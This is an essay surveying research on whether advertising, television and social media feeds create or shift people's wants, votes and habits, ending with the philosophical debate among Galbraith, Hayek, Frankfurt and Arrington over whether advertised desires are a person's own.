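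On 12 September 1957 the market researcher James Vicary announced that he had increased a cinema's sales with messages nobody could see. He claimed that a projector in Fort Lee, New Jersey, had flashed "eat popcorn" and "drink Coca-Cola" over the film for 1/3000 of a second every five seconds for six weeks, and that popcorn sales had risen by 57.5% and Coca-Cola sales by 18.1%. Messaris (2013), in *How to Make Money from Subliminal Advertising and Motivation Research*, recounts the alarm that followed. *The Nation* compared the technique to the invention of the Gatling gun, and a senator warned that teetotallers might find themselves wanting beer.

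Vicary had made up his result. Other researchers tried to reproduce it and failed. Business Insider reports that the cinema's manager had never heard of him and that the cinema was too small for the audience of 45,699 he claimed. In 1962 Vicary told *Advertising Age* that his data were "too small to be meaningful" (Ornes, 2008, *Whatever Happened to . . . Subliminal Advertising*). He also called the experiment "a gimmick", but Scientific American's *How Advertisements Manipulate Behavior* notes that his confession got much less attention than his announcement.

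Psychologists later found that a much weaker version of his idea might be true. In *Beyond Vicary's fantasies*, Karremans, Stroebe and Claus (2006) call Vicary's study a hoax and report two experiments. In one, they flashed the name Lipton Ice 25 times during an unrelated visual task, too briefly for participants to notice, while other participants got a meaningless string of letters. Everyone was then asked whether they would choose Lipton Ice or a mineral water. The hidden name made people more likely to choose Lipton Ice, but only if they were thirsty.

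A warning may be enough to stop a subliminal message from influencing people. The Psychologist describes an experiment in which Thijs Verwijmeren and colleagues showed students the name of a soft drink for 17 thousandths of a second. The name influenced thirsty students, but not if the researchers had warned them to expect a subliminal message. The experiment had 173 students, divided into several groups, so the result needs repeating on a larger scale.

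The thirsty people in these experiments already wanted a drink, and the hidden name affected which one they picked. This doesn't show that a hidden name can make people want something they otherwise wouldn't. The influence may also be brief. *Short- and Long-Term Effects of Conscious, Minimally Conscious and Unconscious Brand Logos* found that a barely visible McDonald's logo still affected how people responded to the brand's name more than five seconds later, but that is little time to influence a purchase.

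Advertisers have little reason to hide their messages. Messaris points out that researchers compared subliminal advertisements with advertisements that had no hidden message, but a company would want to know whether hiding the message works better than showing it. The nearest evidence comes from a product placement experiment with a specially designed video game, in which obvious placements made a product easier to remember and did not make it less appealing.

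### From a liking score to a lasting want

Laboratory experiments on liking usually begin with something people have no opinion about, such as an obscure cartoon character or an invented word, and measure the change within the hour. A lasting want has to persist until the person is in a shop, where habits, prices and other companies' advertisements also influence what they buy. Changing someone's rating of something new is much easier than changing an existing taste.

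*Evaluative conditioning interventions* (2025) pooled results from 23,845 people in studies that used conditioning to change existing attitudes or behaviour. The average effect was 0.21 standard deviations, well under half of what Hofmann and his colleagues had found for conditioning in general. The effect was smaller when researchers measured it after a delay, and there were some signs that studies with disappointing results had gone unpublished. The paper concluded that conditioning is "minimally efficient" at changing attitudes and behaviour.

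No experiment resembles a childhood spent among the same few logos. Small effects might build up over thousands of repetitions, fade between them, or cancel out when rival brands use the same pleasant images, such as beaches. A one-hour laboratory session with students can't show which of these happens. *Evaluative Conditioning* (2023), a survey of the field, lists the relevance of conditioning to everyday life among the field's most important open questions. Sales records are a better place to look for an answer because they show what people bought with their own money.

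## How much advertising changes what people buy and how they vote

Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman (2021), in *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability*, estimated how television advertising affected sales of 288 large American brands of packaged goods, such as Diet Coke. They matched weekly sales in more than 12,000 shops between 2010 and 2014 with the amount of advertising that people in each area saw. For the median brand, doubling advertising would raise sales by about 1% (an elasticity of 0.014), counting later purchases as well as immediate ones.

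Studies like this are difficult mainly because firms advertise most where and when people already want the product. A soup company that advertises in January will sell more soup in January even if its commercials are useless. Shapiro and his colleagues therefore adjusted for the usual sales in each shop, the season and the month. They argue that the remaining differences in advertising are close to random, because stations sell most airtime in bulk and well in advance, so advertisers can't easily target a sudden local rise in demand. They got almost the same results when they compared neighbouring counties that see different amounts of advertising because they belong to different television markets.

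Earlier reviews that pooled published studies put the average long-run elasticity above 0.15, about ten times the new median. Publication bias may explain part of the gap, since researchers and journals are less interested in campaigns that had no effect. Weaker methods may also explain some of it, but when Shapiro and his colleagues left out their adjustments for place, season and time, the median roughly doubled, to only 0.030. The best older evidence comes from experiments in the 1980s in which cable companies sent different amounts of advertising to randomly chosen households. They covered 141 brands and found an average elasticity of 0.05 for established products.

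These differences determine whether advertising pays. The median brand in the 2021 study sold $341 million of goods a year and spent $10.5 million on television advertising. Suppose a brand of that size increases its advertising spending by 1%, or $105,000, and earns 30 cents of profit on each extra dollar of sales.

| Elasticity | Where it comes from | Extra sales | Profit on those sales |
|---|---|---|---|
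| 0.014 | Median in the 2021 study | $48,000 | $14,000 |
| 0.05 | Cable experiments of the 1980s | $171,000 | $51,000 |
| 0.15 | Earlier pooled averages | $512,000 | $153,000 |

The extra advertising covers its cost only if the elasticity is 0.15. Shapiro and colleagues did a fuller calculation and estimated that advertising in a typical week lost money for more than 80% of the brands. About a third of the brands were better off with their actual advertising than with none. Managers may keep spending because they believe the inflated estimates or fear for their jobs if a campaign turns out to have been a waste.

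The study covered established brands, which most shoppers already knew. A new product has more to gain from advertising, because people can't want something they have never heard of.

### The eBay experiments

Online advertisers can track a person from an advertisement to a purchase, but this doesn't show that the advertisement caused the purchase. Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2015), in *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness*, tested the effect of advertising at eBay, which was paying search engines to show its advertisements above the ordinary results, including when people searched for the word "eBay". When the company stopped buying advertisements for that word, it got 99.5% of the lost clicks back through the free link to eBay on the same page.

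The researchers then switched off eBay's other search advertisements on Google in about 30% of American regions, chosen at random, and sales there barely fell. The advertisements attracted new and occasional customers, but most of the money went on clicks by regular customers who would have bought anyway, so on average eBay lost money on the advertisements. A small shop that nobody can find without an advertisement would probably get much better results from advertising.

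### Why a profitable campaign can be hard to detect

Few companies have enough customers to learn much from an experiment like eBay's. Lewis and Rao (2015), in *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, analysed 25 online experiments by large American retailers and financial firms, most of which reached millions of people. In the median experiment, the range of uncertainty for the return on advertising was more than 100 percentage points wide. A firm might learn only that its return was somewhere between a 50% loss and a 50% profit.

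Advertising's effect on sales is hard to measure because purchases vary enormously from person to person. An earlier version of the paper, *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2013), gives an example based on typical figures from the experiments. A retailer spends 14 cents per person on a two-week campaign and hopes for a 25% return, so it needs 17.5 cents of gross profit per person. If gross profit is half the sale price, the campaign has to raise sales by 35 cents per person.

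People spend an average of $7 with the retailer during the campaign, so 35 cents is a rise of 5%. But most of them buy nothing and a few spend hundreds of dollars, which makes the standard deviation $75. If the retailer shows the advertisement to one random group and not to another, the two groups will spend different amounts just by chance. The usual size of that chance difference, in dollars per person, is

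75 × √(2/n)

where n is the number of people in each group. With 100,000 people in each group, it comes to 34 cents, about as much as the effect the retailer is looking for. The experiment would then fail to detect this very successful campaign 74% of the time. With a million people in each group, the chance difference falls to 11 cents and the effect stands out.

That only shows that the campaign had some effect. To distinguish a 25% return from breaking even, the retailer has to detect a difference of 7 cents. This is a fifth of 35 cents, so it takes 25 times as many people, or 50 million in all.

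A firm that compares people who happened to see an advertisement with people who didn't can badly misjudge the advertisement's effect. Suppose the advertisement costs half a cent to show and each sale earns $30. It breaks even if it persuades one viewer in 6,000. If the people who saw it were already one percentage point more likely to buy, that difference is 60 times the effect the firm needs to measure.

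A finding of "no significant effect" is therefore weak evidence that an advertisement did nothing, unless the experiment was enormous. But the estimated effect of television advertising was still small when Shapiro and his colleagues looked only at brands for which their data had at least an even chance of detecting an elasticity of 0.05. The median elasticity for those brands was 0.0085, even lower than the median for all brands.

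### Brand preferences that last for decades

Advertising might also work too slowly for any of these studies to detect. *The Evolution of Brand Preferences* (Bronnenberg, Dubé and Gentzkow, 2010) examined this using people who had moved between American states. The researchers asked 38,000 households where they had lived and matched the answers to their purchases in 238 product categories. The leading brand is often much more popular in one state than in another, so movers take old habits to a place with different prices, store shelves and advertisements.

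When people moved to a state where the leading brand had a different market share, about 60% of the gap between their purchases and those of their new neighbors disappeared immediately. For example, someone who moves from a state where the brand has a 70% share to one where it has 50% will at first choose it about 58% of the time. The rest of the gap took more than 20 years to halve, and traces of it remained after 50 years.

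Short tests of advertising may find so little because brand loyalty builds slowly. In the researchers' model, a year-long price cut raises a brand's share from 50% to 56%, but the share falls back to 50.1% once the old price returns. A burst of advertising could likewise have a lasting effect too small for a test to detect, although decades of such advertising might produce strong loyalty.

The study doesn't show that advertising made preferences last, because people may simply get used to what they buy. Past experience mattered more in heavily advertised categories, but firms may advertise most where loyal customers are worth most. Preferences also lasted a long time in categories with little advertising.

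The researchers measured only how people divided their purchases between the two leading brands in each category. A man who moves to another state and keeps buying the coffee brand popular in his home state may drink no more coffee than his new neighbours, so his loyalty is not evidence that advertising made him want coffee.

### What happens when governments ban advertisements

Advertising bans are a better test of whether advertising increases demand for a whole type of product. If tobacco advertising only moved smokers between companies, banning all of it should barely change the number of smokers.

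In an analysis of 16 studies with about half a million participants, reported by Chadwick (2025), bans on tobacco advertising and promotion were associated with 20% lower odds of smoking and a 37% lower risk of starting. The figure for starting is especially relevant because a person who takes up smoking has developed a new desire, not just changed brands. But most of the studies were observational and had no direct comparison group, and governments that ban tobacco advertising often raise tobacco taxes and restrict smoking in public places around the same time.

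Earlier evidence was less favourable to advertising bans. A 2015 paper, *Overview of systematic reviews on the health-related effects* of tobacco policies, covered four reviews of such bans, and none had found a clear fall in smoking. Partial bans may be one reason, since companies can move their spending to advertising that is still legal. *The impact of tobacco control policies on smoking initiation* describes a comparison of 22 countries between 1970 and 1992 in which comprehensive bans greatly reduced cigarette consumption and partial bans did little. A later comparison of 52 countries found that both kinds of ban reduced consumption. Together, the studies make it likely that tobacco advertising adds to the number of smokers, but they don't give a reliable estimate of how many it adds.

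There is a similar disagreement about food advertising. In February 2019 London's transport authority, whose sites accounted for about 40% of spending on outdoor advertising in the city, stopped accepting advertisements for food and drink high in fat, salt or sugar. *Changes in household food and drink purchases following restrictions on the advertisement* (Yau, Berger and colleagues, 2022) compared the shopping of 977 London households with that of 993 households in the north of England. Over the next 44 weeks, the London households bought 6.7% fewer calories from these products than expected from the earlier trend and the northern households' purchases, a difference of about 1,000 calories per household per week. For chocolate and sweets the difference was 19.4%. Purchases rose in both places, but less in London.

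Bristol introduced a similar policy in 2021, and it took full effect in April 2022. *Evaluating the changes in household purchases of foods and drinks* (Buckland, Sillero-Rejon and colleagues, 2026) found no sign that it worked. Purchases of unhealthy food were 6.1% higher than expected, with a plausible range from 0.7% lower to 12.9% higher. The council owned only about 30% of the city's outdoor advertising space, so residents may still have seen many advertisements for unhealthy food. Another possibility is that something other than the advertising policy caused the difference in London. Households in London and the north of England differ in many ways, and the comparison is valid only if their shopping would otherwise have changed in parallel.

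Advertisers can also respond to a ban by advertising elsewhere. When the UK restricted junk-food advertisements during children's television programmes in 2007, companies moved them to programmes with a mixed audience. According to independent research cited by Yau and colleagues, children saw as many junk-food advertisements as before.

The UK went further on 5 January 2026, when it banned advertisements for less healthy food on television before 9 p.m. and paid online advertisements for it at any hour. Rai (2026), in *UK enforces strict junk food ad ban on daytime TV*, notes that companies can still advertise a brand without showing a product, and that critics see spending moving to billboards. The UK government's *Landmark junk food ad ban to protect kids' health* forecasts that the ban will remove up to 7.2 billion calories a year from children's diets. The UK has about 14 million children,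 so this is less than two calories per child per day. The government expects this reduction to result in 20,000 fewer children with obesity.

### Political advertising

Voters in a presidential election are unusually hard to persuade, because most have a party and already know a lot about the candidates. During the 2016 American campaign, the political scientists Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck ran 59 experiments in which 34,000 people saw either real campaign advertisements or an unrelated commercial and then answered questions about their views. They published the results in 2020 as *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context, message, sender, or receiver*. The advertisements moved opinions of a candidate by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. They moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Some experiments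 with chatbots have found much larger shifts.

Advertisements with a small average effect can still have large effects on particular people. Coppock and his colleagues looked for such effects and found little evidence of them. Attack advertisements worked about as well as positive ones, and the effects were similar for Democrats, Republicans and independents.

These experiments measured opinions soon after people had watched an advertisement they might have ignored at home. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, combined 49 field experiments on real campaigns. Their best estimate was that campaign contact had, on average, no effect on which candidate people chose in a general election. Campaigns sometimes persuaded people months before the vote, but the effect had faded by election day. Campaigns were more persuasive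 in primaries and referendums, where voters can't just follow their party. Most of the experiments tested letters, phone calls and visits, however, so they are weaker evidence about television.

Television advertising may change an election result without changing many voters' minds. In *Political Advertising and Election Results* (2018), Jörg Spenkuch and David Toniatti compared neighbouring counties in different television markets during three presidential elections. A one-standard-deviation increase in a party's advertising advantage raised its vote margin by about half a percentage point. Total turnout hardly changed, and the advertising seems to have worked mainly by affecting which party's supporters voted. Half a point would decide only a very close election, and the other party can cancel the effect by buying more advertisements.

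### Matching advertisements to personality

Averages like these may understate what an advertiser can do by giving each person a different message. The consultancy Cambridge Analytica, which worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, made this idea notorious when it boasted that it could target voters by personality. The best-known field evidence is *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion* (2017), by Sandra Matz, Michal Kosinski and colleagues.

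Facebook did not let advertisers target people by personality, so researchers targeted people who had liked pages popular with extraverts or with introverts. In one experiment, they showed women either a lively, sociable advertisement for a beauty retailer or a quieter one. Women whose advertisement matched their presumed personality were about 50% more likely to buy something.

The campaign reached 3.1 million people and led to 390 purchases. If the matched and mismatched groups were about the same size, roughly 15 per 100,000 people bought something in the matched group and 10 per 100,000 in the mismatched group. That difference would be valuable to a retailer, but almost nobody in either group bought anything.

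Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson objected in 2018 that the experiment had not randomly assigned people to advertisements. Facebook's software chose who saw each one, and it may have shown the matched advertisements to people who were more likely to buy. Matz and her colleagues replied that this was very unlikely to explain their results, since extraverts and introverts had each responded better to the advertisement designed for them. That makes their conclusion more plausible, but the software could have chosen people differently for each combination of audience and advertisement. A convincing test would randomly assign each person to an advertisement before the software selects who sees it.

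### Is targeted advertising overvalued?

Tim Hwang, who used to work on AI policy at Google, argued in *Subprime Attention Crisis* (2020) that companies pay far too much for targeted advertising. He compared the market to the one for American mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis, in which investors bought assets whose quality they could not judge. In *Automated Influence and Value Collapse* (2024), the philosopher White uses Hwang's evidence to dispute the idea that such advertising controls people. That evidence includes fraudulent and accidental clicks, and studies suggesting that online advertisements have little or no effect on the vast majority of people.

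Fraudulent clicks are a good reason to think that advertisers overpay. An advertisement can fail to affect most people and still be worth buying, because one that costs half a cent may need to persuade only one person in 6,000 to break even. The eBay experiments support Hwang better, since they compared the extra sales with the cost and found a loss. Lewis and Rao's calculations do too, because if firms can't tell whether their advertising pays, competition won't do much to correct a price that is too high. Lewis and Rao also found that otherwise similar firms in the same industry spend vastly different amounts on advertising, as one would expect if many of them are guessing.

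The profitability of advertising does not show whether it creates wants. A cola company can profit from advertisements that win over a rival's customers without making anyone want cola more than before. An advertisement can also lose money and still persuade a few teenagers to start vaping.

Shapiro and colleagues estimated how a brand's sales changed when its main competitor advertised more. On average, sales stayed about the same, which is some evidence that advertising doesn't mostly move people between brands. But the estimates varied widely from brand to brand, and a brand that gains 1% from doubling its advertising may take those sales from several competitors, so each one's loss would be very hard to detect.

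## What saturated media does to aspirations, opinions and use of time

Experiments on advertising usually compare people who see a campaign with people who see less of it or none. Everyone in both groups grew up among brands, commercials and television families. If a lifetime of this changes what people hope for, it has changed both groups, and the comparison can't detect it.

Researchers have two main ways around this problem. The first is to compare places that got a new television channel at different times, since a channel rarely reaches a whole country at once. Suppose one town gets a channel in 1980 and a similar town gets it in 1990. During the 1980s, yearly births fall by 20 per 1,000 women in the first town and by 15 in the second. Births in the first town would probably have fallen by 15 without the channel, so the channel's estimated effect is the remaining 5. This works only if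 births in the two towns would otherwise have fallen at the same pace. It also measures the effect of getting the channel ten years sooner, which may be smaller than the effect of having it at all.

The second method is to pay randomly chosen people to give up a service, so researchers don't have to assume that two towns were alike. But a month without Facebook can't undo ten years of using it, and people who quit still live among friends who use it.

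### Television, families and votes

The share of Brazilian households with a television rose from 8% in 1970 to 81% in 1991. Most Brazilians watched the evening soap operas, or novelas, of a single network, Rede Globo. *Soap Operas and Fertility* (La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea, 2008) examined 115 of these novelas and found that 72% of the main female characters aged 50 or under had no children and 21% had only one. At 1970 birth rates, a Brazilian woman would have had about six children.

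The researchers compared areas that received Globo's signal at different times. Conversable Economist's *Brazilian Soap Operas and Fertility Rates* (2012) gives their final estimates. In areas with the signal, a woman's chance of giving birth in a given year was 0.5 percentage points (5%) lower, about the same difference as is associated with 1.6 more years of schooling. The signal would account for about 7% of the decline in Brazilian fertility over the period.

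The main doubt is whether Globo first reached places where families were already about to shrink. La Ferrara and colleagues found that births fell only after the signal arrived. They also note that governments often gave broadcasting licences to political allies, which makes it less likely that the network's spread followed trends in family size. A rival network that showed imported programmes had no significant effect on births, so the novelas themselves probably mattered.

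Parents paid attention to the novelas. In areas with the signal, there was a 33% chance that the 20 most popular baby names included the name of a main character from that year's novelas, compared with 8.5% elsewhere. But the census did not record how many children women wanted. Some women may have come to want a smaller family, while others may have already wanted one and learned from the novelas that it was socially acceptable.

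*The Power of TV* (2009), by Robert Jensen and Emily Oster, used survey data on attitudes in 180 Indian villages from 2001 to 2003. Cable television reached 21 of the villages during those years. Women there became less likely to say that a husband could be justified in beating his wife, less likely to want their next child to be a boy, and more likely to report having a say in household decisions. On these measures, 45% to 70% of the gap between rural and urban women disappeared within two years.

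That is remarkably fast, and a later check weakened the result. Iversen and Palmer-Jones (2018), in *All You Need is Cable TV?*, reproduced most of the findings from the original data but found no effect on women without any schooling, who made up 54% of the sample. They also found that Jensen and Oster had misdescribed one of the six questions about beating. Jensen and Oster had described it as concerning a wife whose parents had not provided the expected jewellery or money, but the interviewers had asked about a wife who misused household money. Without that question, the effect on attitudes to beating was smaller and only marginally significant. So few villages got cable during the survey that some of the positive findings may be due to chance. Television may also have taught some women which answers an educated interviewer would approve of.

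The Italian evidence concerns votes, which are harder to fake. Silvio Berlusconi built up his television network, Mediaset, in the early 1980s, about a decade before he entered politics. It showed soap operas, cartoons, quizzes and sport, and had no news programmes until 1991. *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* (Durante, Pinotti and Tesei, 2017) compares neighbouring municipalities that received stronger or weaker signals in 1985, when Mediaset reached about half the population. It adjusts for how strong each signal would have been on flat land, so the remaining differences come mostly from hills that happened to block the signal.

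Early access to Mediaset raised the vote for Berlusconi's party by about 1 percentage point in 1994, and the effect lasted through five elections, until 2008. The effect was close to 10 points among people who first had access before the age of 10 or at 55 or over, the two groups that watched the most television. Those who had access as children did worse on literacy and numeracy tests as adults and took less interest in politics. Durante and colleagues suggest that this made them more receptive to Berlusconi's simple language. Entertainment may have influenced the older viewers mainly by attaching them to the channels, which made them more likely to watch Mediaset's strongly pro-Berlusconi news when it began.

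No figures survive on who was watching in the early 1980s, so the researchers had to treat a strong signal as evidence that people watched. The explanation for younger viewers is less certain than the effect on votes, because early television could have both lowered test scores and increased support for Berlusconi without one causing the other.

### Advertising and life satisfaction

These television studies can't separate the effects of programmes from those of the commercials between them. *Advertising as a Major Source of Human Dissatisfaction* (Michel, Sovinsky and colleagues, 2019) examined advertising directly, comparing total advertising spending in 27 European countries from 1980 to 2011 with about 900,000 people's ratings of their life satisfaction, from one to four. When a country's advertising spending rose, satisfaction tended to fall over the next few years. A doubling of spending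 was associated with a 3% drop in satisfaction, or 0.09 points. That is about half the difference associated with being married and a quarter of that associated with being unemployed.

Their explanation is that advertising makes people want things they can't have, or makes them less content with what they own. The result held up when they adjusted for national income, unemployment and lasting differences between countries, and falls in satisfaction did not predict later rises in advertising. But they accept that their data can't strictly establish a cause.

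The number of people surveyed makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Advertising spending is one figure per country per year, so the study effectively compares 27 countries over about three decades, and much else changed in those countries. A country that opens its economy may get more advertising, more consumer debt and less secure jobs at the same time. *Advertising as a major source of human dissatisfaction* (Michel, Sovinsky and colleagues, 2019), a shorter account of the study, includes a chart of a simple comparison between three groups. Eight of the ten entries in one group are former communist countries, where advertising was not the most important change after 1989. The link also appeared when the other countries were analysed on their own.

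Only newspaper and magazine advertising had a large and statistically significant link with lower satisfaction; television, radio and cinema advertising did not. If advertising makes people unhappy by showing them lives they can't afford, we would expect television commercials to do this at least as much as newspaper advertisements.

### Paying people to leave Facebook

In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid a random group of American Facebook users $102 each to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. This freed an average of an hour a day. The group spent less time online overall and more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family. Their well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations. They knew less about the news, but their political views became less polarized. After the payments ended, they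 used the Facebook app about 22% less than the comparison group.

A much larger study, which Allcott also worked on, found a different result on politics. About 35,000 Facebook and Instagram users took part before the 2020 election, and some of them left for six weeks. Leaving had almost no effect on polarization. Leaving Facebook may have reduced votes for Donald Trump, but *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) notes that this result missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance. Users' emotional state improved by about 0.06 standard deviations without Facebook and 0.04 without Instagram.

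Both studies therefore suggest that people feel slightly better after a few weeks away from Facebook. But researchers cannot hide from participants that they have left, and participants may expect leaving to make them feel better.

### Changing what the feed shows

Researchers can hide a change to the order of posts much more easily. During the 2020 election, Meta let academics replace the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with feeds that put the newest posts first. The researchers reported in 2023 that this changed how much political content people saw and made them less active on the apps, but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) lists similar results from experiments that reduced reshared posts, posts from like-minded sources or political advertisements.

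Gauthier and colleagues suspected that switching an algorithm off might not reveal the effects it had already had. In the summer of 2023, they paid 4,965 American users of X to use either the ranked feed or the chronological one, randomly assigned, for about seven weeks. Switching from the chronological feed to the ranked one moved users' opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Users who made this switch were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no effect on opinions.

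The reason may be that people who were new to the ranked feed started following conservative activists whose posts it showed them. Users who follow these accounts still see their posts after returning to a chronological feed. If the same thing happened on Facebook, the Meta experiments would have missed it. But only 24% of the X users had been using the chronological feed before the experiment, and they may react differently to a change than other users would. The results also come from one platform in one summer, and X's algorithm favoured conservative posts at the time.

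Neither switch affected hostility between supporters of different parties, but a more targeted change did. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) gave 1,256 X users a browser extension that used a language model to find posts expressing partisan hatred or support for undemocratic practices. For a week, it moved those posts down in some people's feeds and added more of them to others'. On a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), people who saw fewer of the posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than a comparison group, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Both differences were only just statistically significant. About three-quarters of the participants noticed no change in their experience of X.

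Stray and colleagues tested five new ranking algorithms on 9,386 users of Facebook, X and Reddit for six months around the 2024 election. Most of the algorithms promoted constructive posts or ones likely to appeal to both parties, and one added reliable news. On average, the algorithms narrowed the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other party by about 1.5 degrees. People spent about 20 seconds more per day on X and about 20 seconds less on Facebook. Their well-being and support for political violence didn't change.

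Some experiments found that feeds affect partisan hostility and others did not, probably partly because they changed feeds in different ways. A chronological feed still contains angry posts from the accounts a person follows, whereas Piccardi and his colleagues moved the angry posts. There is also little sign that effects on hostility grow with time, since six months of new rankings had no larger effect than a week of moving hateful posts. That comparison is rough, because the algorithms differed and the six-month experiment could not change what people saw on their phones.

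### Using something while wishing not to

Mark Zuckerberg defended Meta by saying that people use something more if it is valuable to them, yet many people say they spend more time on social media than they would like (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026, *Digital addiction*). People make similar complaints about television and snacks, so a complaint alone is weak evidence against his claim. A better test is whether people restrict their own use when they get the chance.

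The same three economists ran this test in 2020 with about 2,000 American adults and reported it in *Digital Addiction* (2021). An app recorded how long each person spent on Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and a few other services. For three weeks, the researchers paid a randomly chosen group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use. The group cut 56 minutes a day, and in the three weeks after the payments stopped, they still used the services 19 minutes a day less than people who hadn't been paid. Using the services evidently makes people want to use them more later.

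Someone who reads every night may be glad of the habit, so a habit isn't necessarily a problem. To see whether people wanted to change theirs, the researchers let another random group set daily time limits for themselves, without paying them to do so. Those people used the services 22 minutes less a day, or about 16%. Someone who is happy with how she spends her evenings has no reason to lock herself out of Instagram. Like the smoker who wants not to want cigarettes, people who set such limits expect to have a desire later that they would rather not have.

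Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. This figure is higher than the 16% partly because it includes the longer-term effect of breaking the habit. It comes from an economic model of the experiment, so it depends on more assumptions than the 22-minute figure does.

Some of that remaining use may be unwelcome. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues asked more than 1,000 American college students how much money they would need to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. If other students stayed, they wanted an average of $59 to leave TikTok and $47 to leave Instagram. By the usual economic reasoning, the apps were worth that much to them. But when asked about an arrangement in which the other students at their university would leave too, they were instead willing to pay an average of $28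 for it on TikTok and $10 on Instagram.

These answers are consistent if a student stays on TikTok partly to avoid being the only one who isn't there. She would miss out on jokes and party invitations if she left alone, but not if everybody left. The first question measures how much worse off she would be if she left alone, which is not the same as how much better off TikTok makes her. The amounts for everybody leaving are less certain, because students had to imagine a campus without the app and may not have believed that it would happen.

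A student can be in this trap even if she has perfect self-control. She uses TikTok because it is her best choice given what everyone else is doing, and a personal time limit would only cut her off from her friends. People who break their own resolutions to use an app less have a different problem, and a limit could help them even if nobody else had one. Meta's settlement with the American states applies default limits to all its users under 18 at once, so it could help with both problems, unless teenagers turn the limits off or move together to another app.

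## Whether a desire created by advertising is a person's own

Someone who sets a time limit on Instagram has a desire she would rather not have. But people don't mind having most of the desires that advertising encourages. A man sees a commercial for a jacket, buys the jacket and is happy with it. Economists and philosophers disagree about whether it matters that an advertiser made him want it.

### Galbraith's dependence effect

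The economist John Kenneth Galbraith gave the best-known argument that it does matter. Americans in the 1950s were far richer than their grandparents, but economists still treated higher production as urgent. They reasoned that people wanted more goods, and they refused to rank a wish for a more expensive car below a wish for more food. Galbraith (1958), in *The Affluent Society*, objected to this reasoning. His argument runs roughly as follows:

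1. Economists justify producing more goods by pointing out that people want them.
2. This works only if people would have the wants without the production.
3. In a rich society, production creates many of the wants that it satisfies.
4. So those wants cannot justify the production.

Galbraith imagined a man whom demons attack every morning, filling him with a passion for silk shirts one day and orange squash the next. It would make sense to get him the shirts. But if he had bred the demons himself, and each new shirt stirred them up further, he might do better with fewer demons than with more shirts. Galbraith thought there was a good case for satisfying frivolous or even immoral wants, as long as the effort to satisfy them had not created them.

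John Kenneth Galbraith used the term "dependence effect" for the way wants depend on production. The effect comes partly from advertising and partly from people copying their neighbours. He concluded that economists could no longer assume that a society with higher production was better off, since it might just have more wants to satisfy. He also thought that Americans spent too much on private goods and too little on schools and clean streets.

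Galbraith's second, weaker argument is that people can't urgently want something if a company has to advertise to make them want it. A hungry man doesn't need anyone to tell him to want food. But people can badly need something they have never heard of, as the public needed smoke alarms before being told about them.

### Hayek's reply and what survives it

Friedrich Hayek, an economist and leading defender of free markets, agreed that production creates most wants but denied that this makes them unimportant. In *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"* (1961), he suggested that people are born wanting only food, shelter and sex, and learn to want everything else by seeing others enjoy it. Nobody wanted Jane Austen's novels before novels existed, and schools work hard to teach children to enjoy literature. Hayek argued that if wants learned from others were unimportant, literature and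 most of civilization would be worthless.

Hayek also thought Galbraith did not clearly distinguish influencing wants from determining them. Each company tries to win customers over, but so do its competitors, and customers also learn from one another. Hayek conceded that Galbraith's conclusions would have some validity if producers could deliberately decide what people want, but he thought it obvious that they could not. Economics textbooks made the same point with the Edsel, a new car that Ford failed to sell.

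The sales evidence supports Hayek's view when applied to single companies. If doubling a typical brand's television advertising raises its sales by about 1%, the company is not determining what anyone wants. But the combined effect of all advertising could be larger. Rival soft-drink companies disagree about which drink is best, but they all promote soft drinks and none of them advertises tap water. Hayek treated the combined effect as just one part of the environment in which people form their tastes. That may be true, but companies design and pay for that part to sell their products.

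Hayek's example of literature refutes the claim that a want doesn't matter if other people created it, but a narrower version of Galbraith's argument still holds. If a company persuades a woman to want something and then sells it to her, getting what she wants doesn't show that she is better off than if the company had left her alone. Teachers defend poetry lessons by saying that poetry gives people pleasure and understanding they would otherwise miss, not by pointing out that their pupils want poetry afterwards.

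Some advertised products pass this kind of test easily. A washing machine saves hours of hard work, whatever made its owner want one. A new cigarette brand is harder to justify. The narrower argument therefore requires people to judge products one at a time, and it doesn't show that public spending would do more good. Hayek pointed out that governments and teachers create wants too.

### Frankfurt's test and Arrington's defence of advertising

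If people learn nearly all their desires from others, a desire can be a person's own without having started with her. Philosophers discuss this as a question of autonomy, the capacity to govern oneself. Harry Frankfurt's influential 1971 account, which Timothy Aylsworth summarizes in *Autonomy and Advertising*, depends on whether a person's desires fit with her second-order desires, meaning her desires about what to desire. On this account, an addict who takes a drug while wishing he didn't want it is acting on a desire that is not fully his own, while one who is content with his craving doesn't have this conflict.

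Robert Arrington, in *Advertising and Behavior Control* (1982), used Frankfurt's test to defend advertising. He wrote that he had not always liked Erik Satie's music, but once he did, the taste was his own. Similarly, a commercial for the hair dye Grecian Formula 16 might make him want to look young again. He argued that if he was happy to have that desire, it was his own, even though he had never felt it before.

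Arrington admitted that he disowned his desire for one heavily advertised steak sauce, but he thought such cases were exceptional. He argued that people accept most of the desires they get from advertising, and that the best evidence is that they repeatedly buy the same products without regret.

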